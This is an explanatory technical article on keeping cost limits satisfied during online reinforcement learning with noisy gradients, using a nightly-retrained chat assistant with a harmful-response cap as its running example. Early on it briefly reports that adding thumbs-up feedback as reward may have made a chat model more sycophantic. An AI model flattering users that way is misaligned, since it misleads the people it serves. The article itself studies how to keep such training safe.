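# Keeping constraints satisfied during online learning when gradients are noisy

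## What it means to obey a constraint while still learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more costs under set limits. It is usually applied to robots, power grids and medical devices. Since 2023 researchers have also applied it to language models, with helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost. Much of the theory concerns the trained system. Keeping costs under their limits during training as well is harder, because the learner has to estimate both reward and cost from samples.

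Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and retrains it every night on that day's user feedback. The company caps the share of harmful requests the assistant may answer at 2%. Each new model serves users the next day. If Tuesday's model answers 3% of harmful requests, the company has broken its cap that day, even if further training brings the rate below 2% by Friday.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the makers of the coding tool Cursor turn users' reactions to their coding model into reward signals and ship a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as often as every five hours. They call the objective "noisy" and say that it takes large batches to see progress. Their safeguard is a set of tests before each release, not a limit inside the training objective. User feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour. In an April 2025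 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, and its early assessment was that this change, combined with others, may have made the model more sycophantic.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has states $s$, actions $a$, a rule for how one state leads to the next, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a cost $c(s,a)$. A policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, which in a neural network are the weights. Running the policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. The expected reward and expected cost are then

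$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d.$$

The feasible set contains every $\theta$ whose true expected cost is at most $d$. The constraint margin is $d - J_C(\theta)$, which is positive inside the feasible set, zero on its boundary and negative when the policy exceeds the limit. If $d$ is 2%, a model whose true harmful-response rate is 1.4% has a margin of 0.6 percentage points. An iterate is the policy after a given update, so the assistant's Tuesday model is one iterate and its Wednesday model is the next.

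Feasibility depends on the true expectation of the constraint function, which nobody observes, so a model can pass a test on a few hundred sampled requests and still lie outside the feasible set.

### Estimating a gradient from samples

To improve the policy, the learner moves $\theta$ in the direction in which $J_R$ rises fastest, the policy gradient. It has no formula for how users will react, so it cannot compute this direction exactly. The REINFORCE estimator needs only the policy's own probabilities and the observed rewards. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write it for one trajectory of $H$ steps as

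$$\hat g(\tau) = r(\tau)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s_0) + \cdots + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{H-1} \mid s_{H-1})\Big].$$

The factor $r(\tau)$ is the reward of the whole trajectory. Inside the brackets, $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the log-probability of the action that the policy took at step $t$, and its gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. The formula sums these gradients over the trajectory and multiplies the sum by the reward, so trajectories with high rewards have a strong effect on the probabilities of their actions. The average over many trajectories from the current policy approaches the true gradient. With the trajectory's cost in place of its reward, the same formula estimates the gradient of $J_C$.

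A variant with the name GPOMDP is more careful about which actions get credit. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, use it in this form:

$$\hat\nabla J_R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r(s_t^j,a_t^j) \sum_{t'=0}^{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t'}^j \mid s_{t'}^j).$$

The outer sum averages over $n$ trajectories, and the middle sum runs over time steps. The inner sum stops at $t$, so a reward at step 5 is credited to the actions at steps 0 to 5 but not to later actions, which could not have caused it.

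Rare costs are hard to learn from. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 1, any other answer has a cost of 0, and the true rate of harmful answers to harmful requests is 2%. A batch of 500 responses to such requests contains about ten harmful answers, and in the plain REINFORCE formula the entire cost gradient comes from those ten. One batch may well contain six and the next fourteen.

### Bias and variance

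Wei and colleagues split the expected squared error of a gradient averaged over $B$ trajectories into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat g_B - g\|^2\big] = \|b\|^2 + \frac{V}{B}.$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $b$ is the bias (how far the estimate is off on average) and $V$ is the variance for a single trajectory. A larger batch shrinks the second term but not the first.

With few samples, variance is a problem, and long episodes can make it worse. For rewards between 0 and 1 that arrive at the end of an episode, Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on $V$ that grows in proportion to the number of steps. When rewards accumulate during the episode, standard bounds grow with the cube of the number of steps.

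Cutting an episode short introduces bias, because a CMDP may run forever while the learner observes only $H$ steps. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, for costs of at most 1 per step, the discounted cost it misses is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is about 0.66 for 500 steps and 0.004 for 1,000, out of a largest possible total of 100. Running more episodes of the same length does not reduce this bias, so the episodes themselves have to be longer.

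A critic is a second network that learns to predict future reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, can substitute the critic's predictions for part of the sampled reward. This usually lowers the gradient's variance, but the critic's mistakes bias the gradient. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic and compares each response with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Across more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found roughly what the formula predicts. PPO generally did better at small batch sizes, and GRPO caught up at larger ones. On mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic once batches reached about 1,000 responses, though PPO still led at the largest batch tested in some of the longer simulated robot tasks. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026)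 states that subtracting even a simple baseline from the reward avoids bias only if the term it adds to the gradient averages to zero.

Stale samples are another source of error. The REINFORCE formula holds only for samples from the current policy, so every update makes the existing samples out of date. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain therefore deploy each new version of Cursor's autocomplete model to users, and they need 1.5 to 2 hours to roll it out and collect the data for the next step. Intermediate models in such a system have to be deployed to users because the next gradient is computed from the data collected there.

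Most training pipelines take several steps on one batch instead of collecting new samples for each one. They reweight each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clip it so that it stops contributing once the ratio has moved past a fixed bound in the direction the update favours. In *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026) compared the reweighted gradient with a fresh estimate from the updated policy. At one checkpoint, the reweighted gradient's squared bias reached 15 to 27 times the noise floor after eight or more updates on the same batch. When they raised the number of updates per batch from 1 to 8 to 32, GRPO's score on a coding benchmark fell from 0.67 to 0.38 to 0.24. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping itself also biases how random the policy's outputs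 become. Plain REINFORCE avoids that bias but is typically less stable and needs more samples.

These experiments optimize reward without a cost limit. A cost gradient from the same estimators has the same kinds of error, and when the cost is rare, those errors are probably larger relative to the gradient.

### Grades of guarantee

"The algorithm satisfies the constraint" can mean at least six different things. Take four nights of the assistant's training, with the cap at 2%:

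| Night | True harmful-response rate | Constraint margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | +1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0% | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5% | +1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5% | −1.5 |
| Average | 2.0% | 0 |

The average over the four iterates meets the limit exactly, but two of them break it. If each of these models receives 10,000 harmful requests, together they answer 800 of 40,000, or 2%.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of harm. Where harm adds up, 800 harmful answers are equally bad in any order, and the average is a fair measure. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, point to settings where the average is not a fair measure, such as automated anaesthesia, in which a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. They use "strong" violation, which adds up only the amounts by which iterates exceed the limit, so iterates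 below the limit don't offset those above it. For the four nights, that gives 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 points.

The guarantees in the literature run, roughly, from weak to strong:

| Guarantee | Requirement | The four nights |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible in the limit | The policies approach the feasible set as training goes on without end | No verdict on a finite run |
| Small violation on average | The average cost exceeds $d$ by at most a small $\varepsilon$ | Met |
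| Zero violation on average | The average cost is at most $d$ | Met |
| Feasible last iterate | The final policy costs at most $d$ | Broken |
| Every iterate feasible | Each policy that an update produces costs at most $d$ | Broken on nights 2 and 4 |
| Every executed policy feasible | The same, and also for any policy run only to gather data | Broken |

The middle rows are not strictly ordered. A run can average zero violation and still have a bad last iterate, as here, or reach a good last iterate after weeks of violations. Only the bottom two rows rule out both cases.

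Most existing theory falls in the upper half. Of the seven policy-gradient algorithms that Ni and Kamgarpour compare, four keep the average violation below $\varepsilon$, one brings it to zero, and another gives a guarantee for the last iterate. Only the log-barrier method they analyse keeps every iterate feasible, and it does so with high probability because it also works from samples.

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that guarantees should apply to the last iterate, because people deploy a single policy rather than an average of all the policies from training. That is right for a robot that is deployed once. But when an assistant is updated every night, each iterate is deployed for a day, so the same argument leads to the stronger requirement that every iterate satisfy the constraints.

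In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) define safe exploration more strictly than Ni and Kamgarpour, who apply the term only to the iterates. Some methods estimate a gradient by running slightly perturbed copies of the policy and asking people to judge the results. A perturbed copy may be infeasible even when the current iterate is feasible, so the stricter definition covers the copies as well. The difference matters whenever a company tests a candidate model on a small group of users before release, because those users interact with a policy that may never become an official version.

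### Refusal as a constraint on expected cost

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus any earlier conversation, and the action is the response. If each exchange is treated separately, every trajectory has one step and the discount factor has no effect. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a finer mapping, in which each token (a word or word fragment) the model produces is an action.

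Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) believed their paper *Safe RLHF* was the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on people's judgements. They asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a full answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Refusing therefore gets a low reward and a low cost. A limit on expected cost makes the model refuse harmful prompts often enough to stay within the limit, even where answering would get a higher reward.

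Dai and colleagues first required every response to every prompt to score as harmless. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and instead limited the average score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes this limit in the form given earlier, with expected cost at most $d$. The cost model in Safe RLHF gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. For example, scores of −2, −2 and +3 average below zero. If the cost is instead 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, $J_C$ over a set of harmful requests is the harmful-response rate.

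The updates are usually fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), in which they freeze the original weights and train only a small adapter, the product of two thin matrices, for each selected weight matrix. The iterate is then the frozen model plus its current adapters.

A cap on the average rate of harmful answers doesn't limit the rate on any single prompt. Given 1,000 harmful test prompts, a model that answers each one 2% of the time meets a 2% cap, and so does a model that always answers the same 20 and always refuses the other 980. Both have the same expected cost, but with the second model, anyone who finds one of those 20 prompts gets a harmful answer every time. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make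 the general objection that a limit on total cost allows violations as long as the total stays within the limit. They instead require a whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors to Safe RLHF that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

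The rate also depends on which prompts are used to measure it. OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A cap of 2% on such a set is much stricter than 2% on ordinary requests. The rate depends on the system prompt too, which is the standing text placed before a conversation. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did, and that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. Changing the system prompt can therefore move a model across the limit even if its weights stay the same.

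## How sampling error carries one update past the limit

Each training update moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$. The learner picks a step $\Delta$ that should raise the reward, and it uses samples to predict how the step will change the cost. If that prediction is too low, the new policy may exceed the limit.

### The one-step bound

Suppose the gradient of the cost cannot change too quickly: between two parameter settings a distance $x$ apart, it changes by at most $Mx$. Such a cost function is "$M$-smooth". Along the straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$, the total change in cost is

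$$J_C(\theta+\Delta) - J_C(\theta) = \int_0^1 \nabla J_C(\theta+u\Delta)\cdot\Delta \; du.$$

At a fraction $u$ of the way along, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most $Mu\|\Delta\|$. This difference adds at most $Mu\|\Delta\|^2$ to the integrand, and the integral of $u$ from 0 to 1 is one half. Therefore

$$J_C(\theta+\Delta) \;\le\; J_C(\theta) + \nabla J_C(\theta)\cdot\Delta + \frac{M}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

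The first two terms are a linear approximation, and the third is the most that curvature can add to it. If the right-hand side is at most $d$, the new policy is feasible.

For CMDPs with costs of at most 1 per step, Ni and Kamgarpour give $M = (M_g^2+M_h)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $M_g$ bounds the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities and $M_h$ bounds their second derivatives. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $M$ is 10,000 times as large as in a one-step problem with the same $M_g$ and $M_h$. An assistant that answers single requests faces a one-step problem, but $M_g$ and $M_h$ are hard to establish for a large neural network.

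The same inequality limits the step size even in a direction that lowers risk at first. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) consider a direction $v$ along which risk initially falls at a rate $s$. A step $\eta v$ is sure to lower the risk as long as $\eta < 2s/(M\|v\|^2)$. Beyond that, curvature may cancel the initial gain. Their theorem requires exact gradients. For sampled gradients, they assume only that the error eventually vanishes, so the theorem doesn't cover any finite batch.

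### Three errors in the forecast

A real learner has only an estimated margin $\hat m$ and an estimated cost gradient $\hat g$. If $m$ and $g$ are the true values, the bound becomes

$$J_C(\theta+\Delta) - d \;\le\; \underbrace{\hat g\cdot\Delta - \hat m}_{\text{forecast}} + \underbrace{(\hat m - m)}_{\text{margin error}} + \underbrace{(g-\hat g)\cdot\Delta}_{\text{gradient error}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{M}{2}\|\Delta\|^2}_{\text{curvature}}.$$

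The learner can compute only the forecast. Even if it keeps the forecast at or below zero, the new policy can cross the limit if the margin was smaller than estimated, if the cost rises faster along the step than the estimated gradient implies, or if the gradient changes over the step.

Suppose an assistant may give harmful responses at most 5% of the time and its true rate is 4.5%, which leaves a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The learner checks 400 responses, finds 16 harmful ones, and estimates a rate of 4.0% and a margin of 1.0 points. It also estimates that the rate rises by 1 point per unit of step length, when the true figure is 1.3. Curvature adds another 0.2 points over a step of length 1.

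| | Step of length 1 | Step of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast cost | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Margin error (points) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gradient error (points) | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| Curvature (points) | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| True cost | 6.0% | 5.2% |

Halving the step halves the gradient error and quarters the effect of curvature, but it doesn't change the margin error, so shorter steps do little to help when the cost is badly measured.

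A reading of 4.0% is not unusually bad luck here. For independent samples, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.045 \times 0.955}{400}} \approx 0.0104,$$

or 1.04 points, which is twice the margin. More than a third of such batches would contain 16 or fewer harmful responses. About a quarter would contain more than 20, which would make a feasible policy look infeasible. If the true rate were 5.5%, a batch of 400 would still show 5% or less almost four times in ten. The learner needs about 6,900 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.25 points, half the margin.

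### Why crossings concentrate near the optimum

Early in training the margin may be wide enough to absorb these errors, but it usually shrinks as the policy improves. If a policy has a positive margin and some small change to its parameters would raise the reward, the learner can make that change without breaking the limit, so the policy is not yet the best feasible one. At the optimum, therefore, either the reward gradient or the margin is zero. The constraint "binds" when only the limit stops the reward from rising further. A cap on harmful answers probably binds for most assistants, because answering more borderline requests tends to raise helpfulness scores.

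Near a binding optimum, a learner with no safety margin aims for a cost of exactly $d$, and the true cost is $d$ plus the forecast error. If that error is as likely to be positive as negative, about half of the updates land outside the feasible set. Larger batches make these violations smaller but not rarer. At a rate of 5%, for example, increasing the batch from 400 to 40,000 samples reduces the standard error from 1.09 to 0.11 percentage points.

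This argument assumes that the constraint binds, training has already reached the boundary, the learner aims at the limit itself, the errors are symmetric around zero, and curvature is negligible. If the learner instead aimed two standard errors below the limit and the errors were normally distributed, only about 2% of updates would cross it.

The symmetry assumption can fail in a way that makes violations more likely. To keep its forecast at the limit, a learner commonly steps along the reward gradient minus a multiple $\beta$ of the estimated cost gradient. Write that estimate as $\hat g = g + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero. The step then contains $-\beta\varepsilon$, so the gradient-error term $(g-\hat g)\cdot\Delta$ contains $\beta\|\varepsilon\|^2$, which is never negative. If the reward gradient is exact and $\beta$ is fixed, the other noise terms average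 to zero. The true cost is then higher than the forecast on average, and more than half of the updates may cross the limit.

Published experiments are broadly consistent with this. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal, a navigation task, four of the methods finished at average costs of 23.7, 24.3, 25.1 and 26.9. PPO-Lag, a common baseline, finished above the limit on four of the nine tasks and below it on five. The constraint doesn't seem to bind on every task, though, since the paper's own algorithm, also called CSPO, finished at 7.1 on one and 4.8 on another. Belouadah and colleagues also consider it too aggressive to aim exactly at the boundary when gradients are noisy. When a policy breaks the limit, CSPO's correction aims to remove only 85% of the excess on locomotion tasks and 30%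 on navigation tasks.

To stay inside the boundary, the log-barrier method that Ni and Kamgarpour analyse needs a number of samples that grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin.

### Confidence over many updates

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any cost between 0 and 1. For $n$ independent samples, the probability that the true mean exceeds the measured mean by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. This is the one-sided version, which fits the problem because only an underestimate of the cost is dangerous. To keep this probability below $\delta$, the learner needs

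$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For an error of at most 1 point with 95% confidence, $t = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives about 15,000 samples.

That is enough for one check. Over 1,000 checks, a 5% chance of error each time allows for 50 bad readings on average. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the checks' individual failure probabilities. The learner can therefore be 95% confident in all 1,000 checks at once if each has a failure probability of at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The formula then gives about 49,500 samples per check, or 49.5 million in total. At one update every five hours, the fastest pace for Cursor's coding model, 1,000 updates take about seven months.

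The union bound holds even when the checks depend on one another, which matters because every policy in a training run depends on the data that shaped the earlier ones. Each check still needs fresh samples from the policy being tested, not the batch that trained it. Ni and Kamgarpour also use the union bound to show that, with $m$ constraints and $T$ updates, every iterate is feasible with probability at least $1-mT\delta$.

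Running a thousand times as many checks multiplies the samples needed for each by only 3.3, because the formula depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. Greater precision increases the number of samples faster. Measuring the rate to within the assistant's half-point margin takes four times as many samples, about 60,000 for a single check and 198,000 per check for 1,000 checks.

These figures are higher than necessary for rare harms. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread between 0 and 1, but a cost that occurs 4.5% of the time varies much less. Under a normal approximation with that smaller variance, 1-point precision requires about 1,200 samples for a single check, or about 6,500 per check when there are 1,000 checks. Both are still well above 400.

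### Choosing batch size and step size together

A learner can make an update safer with a larger batch or a shorter step. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, worked out how to set the two jointly. They define safety as never letting the expected reward fall from one policy to the next, on the assumption that the reward already accounts for any danger. They have no separate cost limit, but their starting point is the one-step bound with the signs reversed:

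$$J_R(\theta+\Delta) - J_R(\theta) \ge \nabla J_R(\theta)\cdot\Delta - \frac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $L$ plays the role of $M$. They then assume that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a gradient estimate $\hat g_R$ from $N$ trajectories is within $\epsilon/\sqrt N$ of the true gradient. For a given batch, the step size with the largest guaranteed improvement is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{N}\,\|\hat g_R\|}\right).$$

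The best step size is $1/L$ with exact gradients, and it shrinks as the possible error grows relative to the estimated gradient. Once the possible error is as large as the estimated gradient, no step can guarantee an improvement, so the best choice is not to update.

Since trajectories cost time and money, Papini and colleagues also maximise the guaranteed improvement per trajectory. The result is a fixed step size and a variable batch size:

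$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2L}, \qquad N = \frac{4\epsilon^2}{\|\hat g_R\|^2}.$$

This batch is just large enough to keep the error below half the length of the estimated gradient. If the gradient becomes ten times shorter as training converges, the batch has to become 100 times larger.

The required batch size also depends on the confidence level. In its general form, their error bound relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which makes $\epsilon^2$ proportional to $1/\delta$. If the learner lowers $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.00005 to cover 1,000 updates, the batch must grow a thousandfold. The tail bound that Ni and Kamgarpour prove for gradients depends on the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so the same change requires about three times as many samples.

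The permitted steps can be very short. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and policy bounds all equal to 1, the formula in Papini and colleagues gives $L$ = 2,000,000, which permits a step size of one four-millionth. Ni and Kamgarpour's formula gives $L$ = 20,000 for the same case. Papini and colleagues ran no experiments and named the number of samples as a concern. They suggest estimating $L$ from data, which would probably work in practice but would lose the guarantee.

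For a separate cost limit, the step has to depend on the margin as well. Ni and Kamgarpour compute a lower confidence bound $\underline m$ on the margin and an upper confidence bound $\bar b$ on how steeply the cost changes along the update. They then cap the length of the step at

$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\underline m}{\sqrt{M\underline m} + 2\bar b}.$$

If both confidence bounds hold, the one-step bound shows that such a step uses at most half of $\underline m$. For example, suppose the cost rises by at most 1 point per unit of step length and $M$ is 1 point per squared unit. A margin of 0.5 points then allows a step of length 0.18, and a margin of 0.05 points allows a step of length 0.02. A larger batch narrows the confidence intervals, which raises $\underline m$, lowers $\bar b$ and allows a longer step.

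### Errors that more samples do not remove

All these sample sizes assume unbiased gradient estimates. Papini and colleagues left critics out of their method because safety guarantees are easier to prove without them. PPO uses a critic and takes repeated clipped steps on each batch. Both bias its gradients, so the gradient error in the one-step bound has a nonzero average at any batch size.

Two analyses from 2026 distinguish the errors that more data reduces from those that remain. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats each round of PPO as one correct gradient step followed by increasingly inaccurate ones. Döring and colleagues prove that the bias of PPO's idealised gradient is at most a constant times $\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|$, the distance from the policy that collected the data. Their convergence bound contains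 a sampling term, $12\sigma^2/N$, that shrinks as the number of samples $N$ grows. The term for the critic's bias doesn't depend on $N$, and the terms for clipped reuse of the batch can grow with $N$. This is because PPO takes one step per minibatch, so with a fixed minibatch size and learning rate, a larger batch means more steps away from the policy that collected the data. Döring and colleagues call their constants "huge", so the bound shows which errors persist without giving a useful estimate of their size.

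Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, include a critic that learns alongside the policy. Part of their bound on the gradient's squared bias shrinks with more fresh data. The rest is proportional to

$$\kappa\left[(1+\sqrt H)^2 + \left(1+\frac{1}{c}\right)^2\right],$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $c$ is the clipping range and $\kappa$ caps the KL divergence, a measure of how far the updated policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the policy that collected the data. Halving $\kappa$ halves both terms. Tighter clipping is not automatically safer, however: at a fixed $\kappa$, narrowing the range from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the clipping term 3.4 times as large. This is an upper bound, and the actual bias need not grow in the same way.

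The bias from the critic is easier to remove. Su and colleagues show that it vanishes when the parameter $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions, equals 1. PPO then uses complete sampled returns, which usually increases variance, and the errors from reuse and clipping remain. In a small eight-step task with 64 updates per batch, they found that critic errors distorted the clipped updates about five times as much with a slow-learning critic as with a fast one.

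Neither analysis includes a cost limit, but the results are relevant to constrained training because some constrained algorithms, such as CSPO, estimate the cost gradient with the same clipped objective that PPO uses for reward. When a method uses such a gradient to correct each step, the gradient's bias carries over to the correction.

Measuring the new policy's cost directly can reveal an overshoot caused by a biased gradient, but only after the policy has run. If the measurement is also biased, it can miss the overshoot. A judge that overlooks one harmful answer in ten will report a rate of 4.95% for a model whose true rate is 5.5%, however many responses it scores.

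## Why Lagrangian methods swing back and forth across the limit

Lagrangian methods, the most widely used family of algorithms for CMDPs, subtract the cost from the reward, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$ that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. They don't test each proposed step against the limit before taking it. They often reach a good policy in the end, but along the way the cost tends to swing from one side of the limit to the other, even if the learner knows every gradient exactly.

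### The two updates

The method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\theta \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big).$$

If a policy is over the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ can push this expression as low as one likes, so the policy cannot be the maximum. If it is within the limit, the minimum over $\lambda$ is just $J_R(\theta)$. The two problems therefore have the same solution. The learner searches for a saddle point, a pair $(\theta, \lambda)$ at which neither variable can improve its side of the expression, by taking gradient steps in both:

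$$\lambda_k = \big[\lambda_{k-1} + K_I\,(J_C(\theta_k) - d)\big]_+, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\big(\nabla J_R(\theta_k) - \lambda_k \nabla J_C(\theta_k)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ and $K_I$ are step sizes, and $[x]_+$ is the larger of $x$ and 0.

As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $K_I$ times the sum of all past differences $J_C(\theta_j) - d$. This sum is the total of past violations minus the amounts by which the cost was under the limit. If training starts from a feasible policy with $\lambda = 0$, the multiplier stays at zero until the first violation. It then rises while the cost is over the limit, so it is highest when the cost has come back down to $d$ and no longer needs correcting.

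### One cycle with exact gradients

Take the chat assistant with its 2% cap, and suppose that training changes only one number, the harmful-response rate $c$ in percentage points. Each extra point is worth one unit of reward, because a less cautious assistant also helps with more borderline requests. With both step sizes equal to 1, the updates are

$$\lambda_k = [\lambda_{k-1} + c_k - 2]_+, \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k + 1 - \lambda_k.$$

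The learner knows both gradients and measures $c_k$ without error. It starts at 1.5% with a multiplier of zero.

| Night | Harmful-response rate | Multiplier after the measurement | Change for the next night (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1.0% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 1.5% | 0.0 | +1.0 |

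Night 7 is the same as night 1, so the cycle repeats, and three of every six models exceed the cap. The saddle point is a rate of 2% with a multiplier of 1, and training circles it without getting any closer. On night 4 the rate is falling but still above 2%, so the multiplier keeps rising and pushes the next two models far below the cap. Delay makes the swings larger. If each measurement reached the multiplier one night late, the first peak would be 4%.

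Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe these dynamics with the equation of a spring. For very small steps the updates become $\dot\theta = \nabla J_R - \lambda \nabla J_C$ and $\dot\lambda = K_I (J_C - d)$, where a dot means the rate of change over training. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

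$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + K_I\,(J_C - d)\,\nabla J_C = 0, \qquad A = \lambda \nabla^2 J_C - \nabla^2 J_R.$$

The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit with a force proportional to the violation, and the matrix $A$ acts as friction. In the one-parameter example, reward and cost are both straight lines, so $A$ is zero and nothing slows the swings. If the reward flattens or the cost steepens as training goes on, there is some friction. Platt and Barr proved in 1988 that the method converges when $A$ is positive definite, meaning that it resists motion in every direction, but $A$ is not guaranteed to be positive definite for a neural network.

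### What noise adds

Noise can start a swing even from the saddle point. Suppose the assistant is exactly there, with a harmful-response rate of 2% and a multiplier of 1. That night, 10 of 400 sampled responses are harmful instead of the expected 8, so the learner estimates a rate of 2.5% and raises the multiplier to 1.5. Even if every later measurement is exact, the next six models have rates of 1.5%, 1.5%, 2.0%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 2.0%, and the pattern then repeats. The overestimate has caused the assistant to violate the limit four and five nights later.

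An error of half a point is common here, since the standard error for 400 responses is 0.7 points, and every night adds a new error. Without friction, the typical size of the swings grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, until the floor under the multiplier limits them. With friction, the swings settle at a size that depends on the strength of the noise.

The policy update is also noisy. Each step contains $\lambda$ times the estimated cost gradient, so the multiplier amplifies any error in that gradient, most of all after a run of violations, when $\lambda$ is large. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole step by $1+\lambda$ to keep its length steady.

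### How violations cancel in the theorems

The multiplier's own update explains why a theorem about average violation can hold while the cost keeps swinging. The floor at zero can only raise the multiplier, so every update satisfies $K_I (J_C(\theta_k) - d) \le \lambda_k - \lambda_{k-1}$. Adding up $T$ updates leaves only the first and last multipliers on the right:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(J_C(\theta_k) - d\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{K_I\,T}.$$

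If the multiplier stays bounded, the upper bound on the average violation shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. This bound applies only to the average, so a single policy can still violate the constraint. In the example, the multiplier returns to zero after six nights, so the average violation over the cycle is zero, even though three models exceeded the cap by a total of 2 points.

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed four algorithms for CMDPs with a finite number of states and actions. Two of them solve a linear program in each episode to find the best policy for the CMDP as estimated so far. For these, they could bound the sum of the positive violations alone, but even the more efficient linear program needs a variable for every combination of state, action and time step, which makes it too large to use for a language model. For the two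 Lagrangian algorithms, they could bound only the signed sum, in which a very safe episode offsets an unsafe one. They called this "cancellation of errors" and left open whether a Lagrangian method could avoid it.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues tested whether violations cancel like this in practice, using a small random CMDP in which reward and safety conflict. The standard Lagrangian algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the experiment, while its average error shrank.

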